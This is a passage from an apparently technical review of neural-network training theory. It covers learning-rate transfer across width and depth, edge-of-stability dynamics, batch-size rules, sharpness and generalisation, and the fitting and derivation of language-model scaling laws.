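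In experiments on transformers with 2 to 128 layers, trained on 300 million tokens, the best learning rate stayed the same across depths only under CompleteP. Earlier work by Yang and others had concluded that no value of α would allow this and that ½ was best in practice. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for efficient training, the loss was much less sensitive to the learning rate, but CompleteP still had the lowest loss.

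For models with 1.5 billion parameters outside their embedding layers, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP at the best shape (32 layers) and 34.4% less at 179 layers. The underlying differences in loss are small; at 32 layers, the loss was 2.286 with CompleteP and 2.302 with μP. The savings also rely on a curve fitted to only three model sizes.

The right rule for scaling the learning rate with depth depends on the architecture. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites an earlier result in which the learning rate shrinks with depth L as L^(−3/2), and proposes a measure of effective depth so that one rule covers both image networks and transformers.

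### Why a narrow model can be enough

The theory concerns infinite width, but the experiments tuned models with a width of only 256. If a model that narrow were close to the infinite-width limit, there would be no reason to train a larger one. The best learning rate must therefore stabilise at a smaller width than the loss does, and the 2022 paper did not explain why.

In *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, Hayou (2025) wrote the training loss of deep linear networks as a polynomial in the learning rate and proved that, under μP, the best learning rate converges to a nonzero limit as the width grows. This result does not guarantee that the best learning rate for a narrow model is close to the limit.

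Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how quickly the convergence must happen. At width n, the best achievable loss differs from its infinite-width value by a, and the best learning rate differs from its own limit by b. The loss is roughly quadratic around its minimum, so a learning rate that is off by b raises the loss by about b². Transfer is fast if b² shrinks faster than a as n grows. They proved that, for large compute budgets, tuning a narrow model beats spending the same compute on tuning and training at a single width exactly when transfer is fast.

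The condition holds for ridge regression on random features, where the setting to tune is the penalty size. Both a and b shrink like 1/n, so quadrupling the width divides the loss gap by 4 and the extra loss from transferring the penalty by 16.

Transfer can also fail under μP. Ghosh et al. trained two-layer networks to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lies outside a ball, a task that requires very many units. The best learning rate kept rising with width, and b² shrank no faster than a. On another artificial task, the best rate for widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks. Transfer therefore depends on the data and the optimiser as well as on the scaling.

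Their explanation for language models divides the decrease in loss into two parts. They averaged the weights over time to remove oscillations, then split the effect of each weight matrix's update at every step into separate directions and ranked these by how much they changed the loss. In four-layer transformers trained with Adam, the top 60 directions accounted for most of the decrease, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models but hardly affected which learning rate was best. The best rate at width 128 was therefore nearly optimal at width 2,048, even though the loss was still improving with width.

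This evidence is qualitative, because measuring the convergence rates in realistic models would take too much compute, and the researchers had to use width 2,048 to approximate infinite width. But the explanation also fits a case where transfer was worse. Muon, a newer optimiser, changes each weight matrix by similar amounts in many directions. With Muon, the reduction in loss was less concentrated in a few directions, and the learning rate tuned at width 128 was noticeably suboptimal in wide models. *MuCon* (2026) combines width and depth rules for Muon's hidden matrices with the usual AdamW treatment of the other parameters.

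### Weight decay and longer training

AdamW, a version of Adam widely used for language models, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. μP lowers η for the hidden weights as a network gets wider, which also weakens their weight decay. In the worked example with λ = 0.1, ηλ for the hidden weights is 0.0008 at width 256, so past updates fade over about 1,250 steps. At width 4,096, ηλ is 0.00005 and past updates fade over about 20,000 steps, so the two networks no longer train in the same way.

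Independent weight decay avoids this by multiplying the weights by 1 − λ, whatever the learning rate. Kosson and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, compared the two versions on LLaMA-style models with up to a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Under μP, the best learning rate transferred well with independent weight decay, less well with no weight decay, and poorly with standard weight decay. They conclude that independent weight decay is a central mechanism of transfer because it keeps the rate of feature learning stable across widths.

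This seriously corrects the original account, which treated weight decay as a separate matter. The infinite-width calculation fixes the number of training steps and then lets the width grow, whereas real language models have widths in the thousands and train for a very long time. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites several studies in which μP helps mainly early in training and needs adjusted weight decay to help for longer. The correction does not undermine the results on depth, because Dey and his co-authors used no weight decay in their 300-million-token tests, and their rules multiply λ by the same factor that divides η, which has the same effect as independent weight decay.

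*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings do not carry over to runs with more tokens without adjustment. Batch size is easier to handle. With stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. For Adam-like optimisers, a theoretical argument gives a rule that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times larger needs twice the learning rate.

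### Finite networks as approximations

Much of this work rests on the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, which Simon and his co-authors call the Discretization Hypothesis. On this view, a larger network is better because it is closer to the ideal system. Width and depth act like the grid resolution in a weather model, where a finer grid gives smaller errors but takes more computation. The same view might extend to learning rate, batch size and data set size.

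The hypothesis implies that finite size usually makes performance worse and is worth accepting only because it saves data, memory or computation. Refuting it would require showing that finite size has a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

The 2022 experiments give some support to the hypothesis about limits. Among transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 trained under μP, wider models matched or beat narrower ones at almost every point in training, though each width was run only once. Under standard scaling, wider networks sometimes did worse, but this does not refute the hypothesis, which assumes a scaling with a sensible limit.

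The phrase "nothing else can provide" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. For example, a narrow linear network can avoid fitting weak, noisy patterns, but so can a wide one if training stops early, so this case is not a counterexample. Simon and his co-authors accept that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise.

A precise version of the hypothesis would have to specify which infinite system the network approximates. Depth alone has two candidate limits. Width and data can also grow together at a fixed ratio, and the result may depend on that ratio. Infinite width with a fixed data set cannot reproduce the way test loss falls with model size, because such a network can fit its data perfectly. The hypothesis could also be true but of little use. In the task with the ball, networks with thousands of units may still have been too far from the limit for it to predict their best learning rate.

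### The dispute over practical value

Critics of learning mechanics object that it has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. They accept scaling rules such as μP as an exception, but argue that engineers could have found them by trial and error or with toy models. Some also say that the engineers they have talked to do not find the academic theory useful for large language models.

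Simon and his co-authors reply that a theory of one component can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole model. They cite rules for scaling hyperparameters, fitted laws for the loss, optimisers with theoretical origins, such as Muon, and data attribution, which uses the neural tangent kernel to estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Lavie and colleagues likewise call μP a notable achievement of modern theory.

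The fitted laws only weakly support this reply, because they came from measurement and still have no accepted derivation. Optimisers and data attribution are better examples because they came from theory, but that does not show how much the theory contributed to their success.

The critics are right that μP did not strictly need the heavy mathematics, because the two-layer linear network is enough to derive its main idea. But a toy model is still theory, and the counting argument also explains why one learning rate cannot suit every layer, which a search over a single rate would not reveal. Experiments then had to fill gaps in the theory. Several groups found that transfer needs independent weight decay before Kosson and his co-authors explained why, and the choice between the two depth scalings stayed open until Dey's group compared them.

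The companies' statements show interest in the method but reveal little about its value in the largest training runs. Microsoft's *µTransfer* reports that Microsoft researchers and colleagues at OpenAI verified μP's practical advantage. Dey's group, which includes researchers from the chip company Cerebras, plans to train large, state-of-the-art language models with CompleteP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* describes μP as used extensively in conventional language models and experimentally in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) examines transfer in models that combine attention with state-space layers, which process text through a running summary. A new architecture or optimiser can require a new derivation, so engineers must still check transfer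 at several small sizes before relying on it for a large run.

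## Measurements of training dynamics and the edge of stability

The scaling rules for wide and deep networks describe how the best learning rate changes with a network's size, but not how the learning rate affects a training run. Researchers have partly answered this by measuring the curvature of the loss during training. In full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from all the training examples, the curvature tends to rise to a level set by the learning rate and stay there. Simon and colleagues count this among the field's simple empirical laws.

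### The stability limit

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction.

Take one weight at a distance x from the minimum of the quadratic loss ½λx², which has curvature λ. The gradient is λx, so a step of gradient descent gives

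x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

The distance shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be below 2/η. Above that limit, each step carries the weight across the minimum to a point further away on the other side. For a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5 and the distance halves at each step. At 210, the factor is −1.1 and the distance is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

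On a quadratic loss with many weights, each eigenvector direction evolves separately, so training diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The two-weight model has a sharpness of 2² + 1² = 5, so its learning-rate limit is 2/5 = 0.4, as found earlier. Standard momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, raises the sharpness limit to (2 + 2β)/η, which is 380 when β = 0.9 and η = 0.01.

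Classical theory extends this to other losses. If the sharpness stays below 2/η, every step reduces the loss. A common rule of thumb is to set the learning rate to 1 divided by the sharpness.

### The experiments of 2021

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) tracked the sharpness of networks during full-batch training. The researchers trained eleven fully connected and convolutional networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, each separately with squared error and with cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer). They also trained a transformer on text, deep linear networks on Gaussian data, and three standard image networks on all of CIFAR-10.

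The sharpness rose during training, an effect called progressive sharpening, until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, it climbed to 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The loss then came back down, whereas on a quadratic loss the run would have diverged. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short-term rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

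A further experiment confirmed that the learning rate was limiting the sharpness. The researchers trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200, then cut it to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness started to rise at once and stopped at the new limit of 300.

Training would be very slow if it avoided the edge of stability. In an approximation of training with infinitely small steps, the sharpness of a VGG network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the stability limit throughout would require a learning rate of less than 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

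The formula 2/η has no fitted constants, so it gives the level of the plateau before a run, but not whether or when the sharpness will reach it. Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and it vanishes in the kernel regime at infinite width. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness drops at the end of training. Researchers still lack a general explanation of why the sharpness rises, although *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reproduces the rise and the plateau in a deep linear network simple enough for proofs.

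### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training at the edge does not diverge. The usual analysis approximates the loss near a point by a quadratic, whose curvature is constant. They added the next term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how the curvature changes. Let u be the steepest direction and S the sharpness. If the weights are displaced by x along u, the gradient is approximately

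∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The first term is the gradient without the displacement. The second pushes the weights back across the minimum and causes the oscillation. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss. It lowers the sharpness, because ∇S points in the direction in which sharpness grows fastest and gradient descent moves against the gradient. This term depends on x², so swings to either side have the same effect and do not cancel.

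A toy loss with two weights, L = ½zx² − 2z, has the same feedback. The curvature along x is z, and the term −2z makes gradient descent raise z, which imitates progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.01z and adds 0.01(2 − x²/2) to z. Training then goes through a cycle.

1. While x is tiny, z rises by 0.02 per step.
2. Once z passes 200, x changes sign at every step and grows.
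3. When x is more than 2 away from zero, z starts to fall. At a distance of 4, it falls by 0.06 per step.
4. Once z drops below 200, x shrinks, and z eventually starts to rise again.

Damian and his co-authors proved that gradient descent stays close to the path that reduces the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The theorem covers a limited number of steps and assumes that progressive sharpening continues, that only one eigenvalue reaches 2/η and that the higher derivatives are well behaved. Their equations accurately predicted the loss and sharpness of two small image networks and a two-layer transformer trained with squared error. In some other runs, especially with logistic loss, a condition on the fourth derivative failed and they needed a more general version. Several eigenvalues often reach 2/η one after another, which makes the motion far more chaotic.

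### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by modelling only the average path. When one averages the expanded gradient over the oscillation, the second term disappears because x averages zero. The third term remains because x² has a positive average, σ². The average path therefore follows the smooth equation

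dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

in which the last term acts as a penalty on curvature. The observed plateau determines σ². For the sharpness to stay at 2/η, the penalty must exactly cancel progressive sharpening, which gives

σ² = 2(−∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖².

In the toy loss, σ² is 4, which corresponds to a typical distance of 2, where z neither rises nor falls. Below the stability limit, the penalty is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow, the path that infinitely small steps would take. When several directions are at the limit, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and the requirement that no Hessian eigenvalue exceed 2/η helps to determine this matrix uniquely.

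The loss along the central flow never rises, even though the measured loss does. Roughly, the weights bounce between the walls of a valley while the central flow runs along its floor. The equation also separates two effects of the learning rate, which sets both the speed of training and the maximum curvature of the regions that training can pass through.

The researchers tested the central flow on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, using a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. The central flow generally stayed close to the actual weights over long stretches of training, whereas gradient flow drifted away once training reached the edge of stability. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) likewise found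 an approximate match in networks with smooth activations.

The method covers gradient descent, RMSProp (Adam without momentum), and a simplified version of RMSProp with one step size for all weights. RMSProp divides the gradient by a running average of its recent size. In the simplified version, oscillations enlarge the gradient, which shrinks the step size until it equals 2/S, the largest stable step size at that point. The chosen learning rate then affects only the strength of the curvature penalty. A higher learning rate often slows training at first but leads to flatter regions where larger steps are possible. When the researchers removed the penalty from the equation, training became slower over the long run.

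The approximation is less accurate at large learning rates, after large spikes and in networks with ReLU activations, and it is often less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error. It does not yet cover momentum or mini-batches, so it does not describe how engineers train language models. Simulating the flow also requires third derivatives and repeated estimates of the top eigenvalues, which is feasible only for small networks, so the flow helps explain the path of a training run but is not a faster way to forecast it.

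The derivation of the central flow is informal, but *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) obtains the flow as a formal limit of gradient descent in a particular regime. Other equations capture more of the oscillation. *Edge Flow* (2026) has a separate equation for the oscillation's size, so it reproduces the overshoot when the sharpness first reaches the stability threshold. On a convolutional network, Edge Flow and the central flow both matched the measurements and were closer to each other in weight space than either was to gradient descent. In a two-dimensional example, *Rod Flow* (2026) follows gradient descent precisely, while the central flow moves along the boundary of the stable region.

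### Mini-batches and language models

In the 2021 experiments with mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, the sharpness did not always settle, and no formula predicted its level. Larger learning rates and smaller batches both led to lower sharpness.

In *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), Andreyev and Beneventano identified a different quantity, batch sharpness, that does reach 2/η. It is the curvature of a mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's gradient, averaged over batches. They left open why the sharpness of the full loss stays lower, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) claims to have found the mechanism.

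The Hessian's top eigenvalue takes too much computation to measure in a large language model, so researchers use proxies that are easier to compute. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) tracked one proxy, critical sharpness, in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Critical sharpness fell rapidly early on, then rose throughout the rest of pretraining and the next stage of training. This is good evidence of progressive sharpening at scale, but a rising curve alone does not show that the model trained at its stability limit. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) examines whether language models typically do.

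Behaviour at the edge of stability also depends on the optimiser. In ordinary gradient descent at the edge, successive updates reverse direction. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Muon without momentum in language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. A generalised form of sharpness still levelled off, but it did not determine whether successive updates reversed direction.

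### Rules for batch size

Engineers use larger batches to spread the work over more processors, and they then have to adjust the learning rate. The linear scaling rule multiplies the learning rate η by k when the batch becomes k times larger, so that one large step replaces k small ones. The small steps move the weights by −η(g₁ + … + g_k), where the g's are the gradients of the small batches. If the weights hardly change during these steps, the large batch's gradient is about the average of the g's, and one step with learning rate kη makes about the same move.

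Adam needs a smaller adjustment because it divides the gradient by its recent typical size. If sampling noise dominates the gradient, a batch k times larger makes that size √k times smaller. Dividing by it then makes the systematic part of each update √k times larger, so the learning rate needs to increase only by the remaining factor of √k. Both rules fail when the batch is so large that noise no longer matters, or when the larger step exceeds the limit set by the curvature.

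*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) measured the best learning rate for batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best rate grew as the batch size to the power 0.558, close to the square-root rule's 0.5, so doubling the batch raised it by about 47%.

The critical batch size marks the point beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns. *Power Lines* (2025) defines it with a fitted curve for the number of tokens D needed to reach a given loss at batch size B:

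D = D_min(1 + B/B_crit).

D_min is the number of tokens needed with very small batches. Dividing D by B gives the number of steps. The table uses example values of D_min = 10 billion tokens and B_crit = 1 million tokens.

| Batch size, tokens | Steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |

Going from the first row to the second cuts the number of steps by 82% while using less than twice as much data. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining steps by less than half and uses more than five times as much data.

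The critical batch size depends mainly on how long a model trains. *Power Lines* cites a fit for a 302-million-parameter model, B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47, by which quadrupling the data nearly doubles the critical size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also found that the relation between batch size and steps changes with the amount of data but hardly changes with the number of parameters. The fitted constants are less dependable than this trend. For 10.4 billion tokens the formula gives about 1.2 million, but in the hypersphere experiments, which used that much data, a batch of 2 million raised the best loss by at most 0.004. Researchers also define the critical size in different ways, so a value from one set-up may not apply to another.

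In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly during training instead of inferring it from gradient noise. It changed similarly in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers therefore trained OLMo 1B with a small batch at first and enlarged it as the critical batch size grew. The model reached a slightly better loss than in its original run, with 43% fewer steps.

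### Predicting the effect of a schedule

Engineers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule raises it, holds it constant for most of the run and then reduces it. In the valley picture, a lower rate makes the weights bounce less and settle towards the floor, so the loss drops quickly.

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) gives a formula for the loss when the learning rate is reduced during training. The formula takes the loss curve of a run with a constant learning rate and subtracts an amount proportional to the product of the reduction in the rate and the gradient noise. On CIFAR-5m, a single constant of proportionality, 0.21, fitted the results well across schedules, model sizes and lengths of training.

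*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives its formula from a solvable model and applies it to language models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. The researchers fitted the formula to runs in which the learning rate dropped 80% and 90% of the way through, and the fitted formula accurately predicted the loss curves for the cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) reports similar success with a formula found empirically. Both groups also used their formulas to design schedules, which resembled warmup-stable-decay and beat the cosine schedule.

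The researchers tested these formulas on schedules they had not used for fitting, so the formulas make real predictions. In the language-model test of the functional scaling law, however, each prediction came from a completed run of the same model, so the test does not show that a small model's curve can predict a large one's. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp et al., 2025) instead compares schedules for large models with the theory of convex (bowl-shaped) losses.

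### Low curvature and generalisation

Many researchers have suspected that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. One argument, based on description length, is that small errors in the weights barely increase the loss at a flat minimum, so one can write the weights with fewer digits. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces this argument to work by Hinton, Hochreiter and others in the 1990s. PAC-Bayes bounds rely on the same tolerance for small errors in the weights.

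Experiments also support a link between sharpness and generalisation. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) cites a 2016 study by Keskar and colleagues that found a correlation between the two in networks trained with large batches. Damian and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent generalised better at larger learning rates, which force the sharpness down. But changing the batch size or learning rate affects more than sharpness, so neither result isolates the effect of sharpness. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a more direct test because it searches for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. It has often improved image classifiers, though it too may have other effects on training.

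Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that networks computing the same function can differ in sharpness. Consider the network f = abx, trained on one example with x = 1 and correct output 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and the sharpness at an exact fit is a² + b². The weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and therefore the same test loss, but the sharpness is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 likewise leaves every output unchanged.

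Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine test loss. It could still correlate with test loss among networks that training produces, since gradient descent may never reach such lopsided weights. In the example, rescaling can raise the sharpness without limit but cannot bring it below 2, so it does not produce flat solutions that generalise badly.

However, *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) constructs arbitrarily flat networks that fit any set of labels, even random ones. These networks are flat because their predictions are extremely confident, and logistic loss has almost no curvature when predictions are confident. The same effect explains why sharpness fell late in training with cross-entropy in the 2021 experiments. Gradient descent with a constant learning rate did not converge to the constructed networks when there were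 many examples. The paper also proves, under further assumptions, that flatness implies generalisation in parts of the input range.

Measurements on trained networks give mixed evidence on whether flatter minima generalise better. *Rényi Sharpness* cites a 2023 comparison of modern architectures in which sharpness was not strongly correlated with generalisation, and reports that a different measure of curvature correlates better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that tighter boundaries between classes can increase sharpness even when a model generalises perfectly. Some functions need sharper minima. Low curvature is at best a rough indicator of generalisation among similar networks trained in similar ways, and the evidence does not establish it as a general cause of low test loss. Some researchers instead measure the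 volume of near-optimal weights.

Curvature may matter more for how a model responds to later changes to its weights. As a proxy for sharpness, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measured how much the predictions of five language models changed when random noise was added to their weights. This sensitivity increased over pretraining, which the paper attributes to the falling learning rate. It argues that fine-tuning then changes a sharper model's internal features more and does more damage to abilities outside the fine-tuning data. The paper checked the proxy against true sharpness only in a model with 14 million parameters.

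## Scaling laws fitted to training runs, and attempts to derive them

Formulas for learning-rate schedules predict one run of a model from other runs of the same model. Engineers planning an expensive run have to predict its loss from much smaller runs. They usually use a scaling law, a fitted power law that gives the loss as a function of model size, data and compute. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws from theory as an open problem.

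### The formula and the best use of compute

The most common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to finite training data. Engineers fit all five constants to the results of many small runs.

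Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to compute the gradient, so the total compute is C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. At the best split, making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Substituting D = C/6N gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

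If α and β are equal, model size and the amount of training data should both grow as the square root of compute. The reducible loss, L − E, then falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the re-fit

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made scaling laws widely known with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. By their fit, ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data.

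Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), finding that model size and training data should grow about equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most evaluations.

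Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups counted parameters. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the disagreement with transformers of only two layers. When they left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.74, close to Kaplan's result. When they included them, the best model size and amount of data grew at nearly the same rate. Earlier studies had also attributed the disagreement to learning-rate schedules, but these small experiments did not need them to reproduce it.

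In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed Hoffmann's data from the published figures and found that Hoffmann's formula fitted the data poorly. Their re-fit raised the data exponent from 0.28 to about 0.37. The table compares the published formula, 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, with the one that Barkeshli and colleagues obtained from the reconstructed data, 1.817 + 477.8/N^0.347 + 2,144/D^0.367. The larger budget in the table is 6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 100 times Chinchilla's.

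| | Published constants | Re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at Chinchilla's budget | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 74 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Best model at the larger budget | 262 billion parameters, 38 trillion tokens | 798 billion parameters, 12.5 trillion tokens |
| Forecast loss at the larger budget, nats per token | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times more | 49 times more |

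Unlike the published formula, the re-fit agrees with the model that Hoffmann's group built. At the larger budget, the two forecasts differ by 0.08 nats, which is more than the reducible loss of 0.07 nats in the re-fitted forecast. The published constants therefore give a loss below the re-fitted floor, which no model could reach if the re-fit were right.

Under the re-fitted constants, choosing the smaller model with 38 trillion tokens would nonetheless raise the loss by only about 0.005 nats over the best model. Because the loss is so flat around its minimum, small errors in the data can change the recommended size a lot. An engineer may care more about the threefold difference in size than the difference in loss, since size determines how expensive the model is to run.

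### How good the fits are

Some groups leave out the floor E and fit a straight line to log loss against log N or log D, which underestimates the exponent. If only one power-law term matters, the loss curve on log-log axes has a local slope of magnitude α(L − E)/L, so a true exponent α of 0.34 looks like 0.085 when the loss is 2.4 and the floor is 1.8. On the Pythia language models, Barkeshli and colleagues found that dropping the floor nearly halved the fitted size exponent.

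They also question the three-term formula. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, its root-mean-square error is about 0.022 nats. Fitting a separate curve E + B/D^β for each model size cuts this to 0.009 but uses many more constants. The exponent β then ranges from about 0.3 to 0.6. A small neural network trained to predict L from N and D had roughly half the formula's mean squared error on held-out runs. Those runs were a random fifth of the data, so the comparison tests interpolation and does not show which method would best predict a much larger run.

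In nearly all their fits, the constants also depended on the range of runs included. Standard confidence intervals leave out this source of error, which matters most for extrapolation.

### Forecasts of large runs

The best-known forecast of a single large run is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant floor, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, it used this fit to predict the model's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. The report claims high accuracy and shows the result on a graph, but gives neither the fitted constants nor the size of the error. This is good evidence that a company can forecast loss from its own carefully matched runs, but outsiders cannot tell how far to trust the next forecast.

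Whole loss curves can also be predictable. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) compares models of different sizes, each trained for the length that makes best use of its compute. The curves nearly coincided after the researchers subtracted the floor and rescaled compute and loss so that both equal 1 at the end of each run. With a decaying learning rate, the curves differed by less than repeated runs of one model with different random seeds. The match broke down when the hyperparameters did not scale properly, so engineers can use a departure from the common curve as a warning early in a large run. The curve's shape does not give the final loss, which still has to come from a scaling law.

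In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) report a related collapse for eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured training time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. When they subtracted from each model's loss the value at which it would level off, the remaining losses followed one curve. But they estimated this value separately for each model from its completed run, so the collapse describes these runs and doesn't predict a new one.

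### From loss to task performance

Users care whether a model answers correctly, and a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in accuracy. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability 0.90, independently of the others, the model succeeds 0.5% of the time. At 0.95 it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 0.99 about 61%. Someone who tested only the weaker models would see almost no progress, although the per-token probability was improving steadily.

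Researchers can partly avoid this by predicting an intermediate quantity. For Llama 3, Meta's researchers first predicted the log-probability that the model would give to the correct answers on a benchmark, then converted this to accuracy with a curve fitted to smaller and older models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude in compute only slightly underestimated the largest model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. OpenAI similarly predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI also described a task called hindsight neglect, on which accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew but rose again with GPT-4.

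Such successes may not be typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely. One reason for this unreliability is that a task may depend on a tiny part of the text that hardly affects the average loss.

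### An exponent derived from a power-law spectrum

The fitted formula does not explain why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponents. Kernel regression gives the clearest derivation. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, start from a wide network whose kernel eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank k, as they do for many real data sets. Suppose

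λₖ = k^(−a) and vₖ² = k^(−b),

where vₖ is the target's coefficient on the k-th eigenfunction and a and b are both above 1. When the ridge δ is large, training on n examples recovers a fraction λₖ/(λₖ + δ/n) of each coefficient. The exponent follows in four steps.

1. The fraction is one half where λₖ = δ/n, which happens at rank k* = (n/δ)^(1/a). Training learns most of each coefficient below this rank and little of those above it.
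2. The unlearned coefficients contribute an error of about Σk^(−b), summed over k > k*. Replacing the sum by an integral gives k*^(1−b)/(b − 1).
3. For ranks below k*, training misses a fraction of about (δ/n)k^a. The resulting error is (δ/n)²Σk^(2a−b). Since δ/n = k*^(−a), this is about k*^(1−b)/(2a − b + 1), which has the same power of k* as long as b is less than 2a + 1.
4. Both parts are proportional to k*^(1−b), and k* is proportional to n^(1/a). The error therefore falls as n^(−(b−1)/a).

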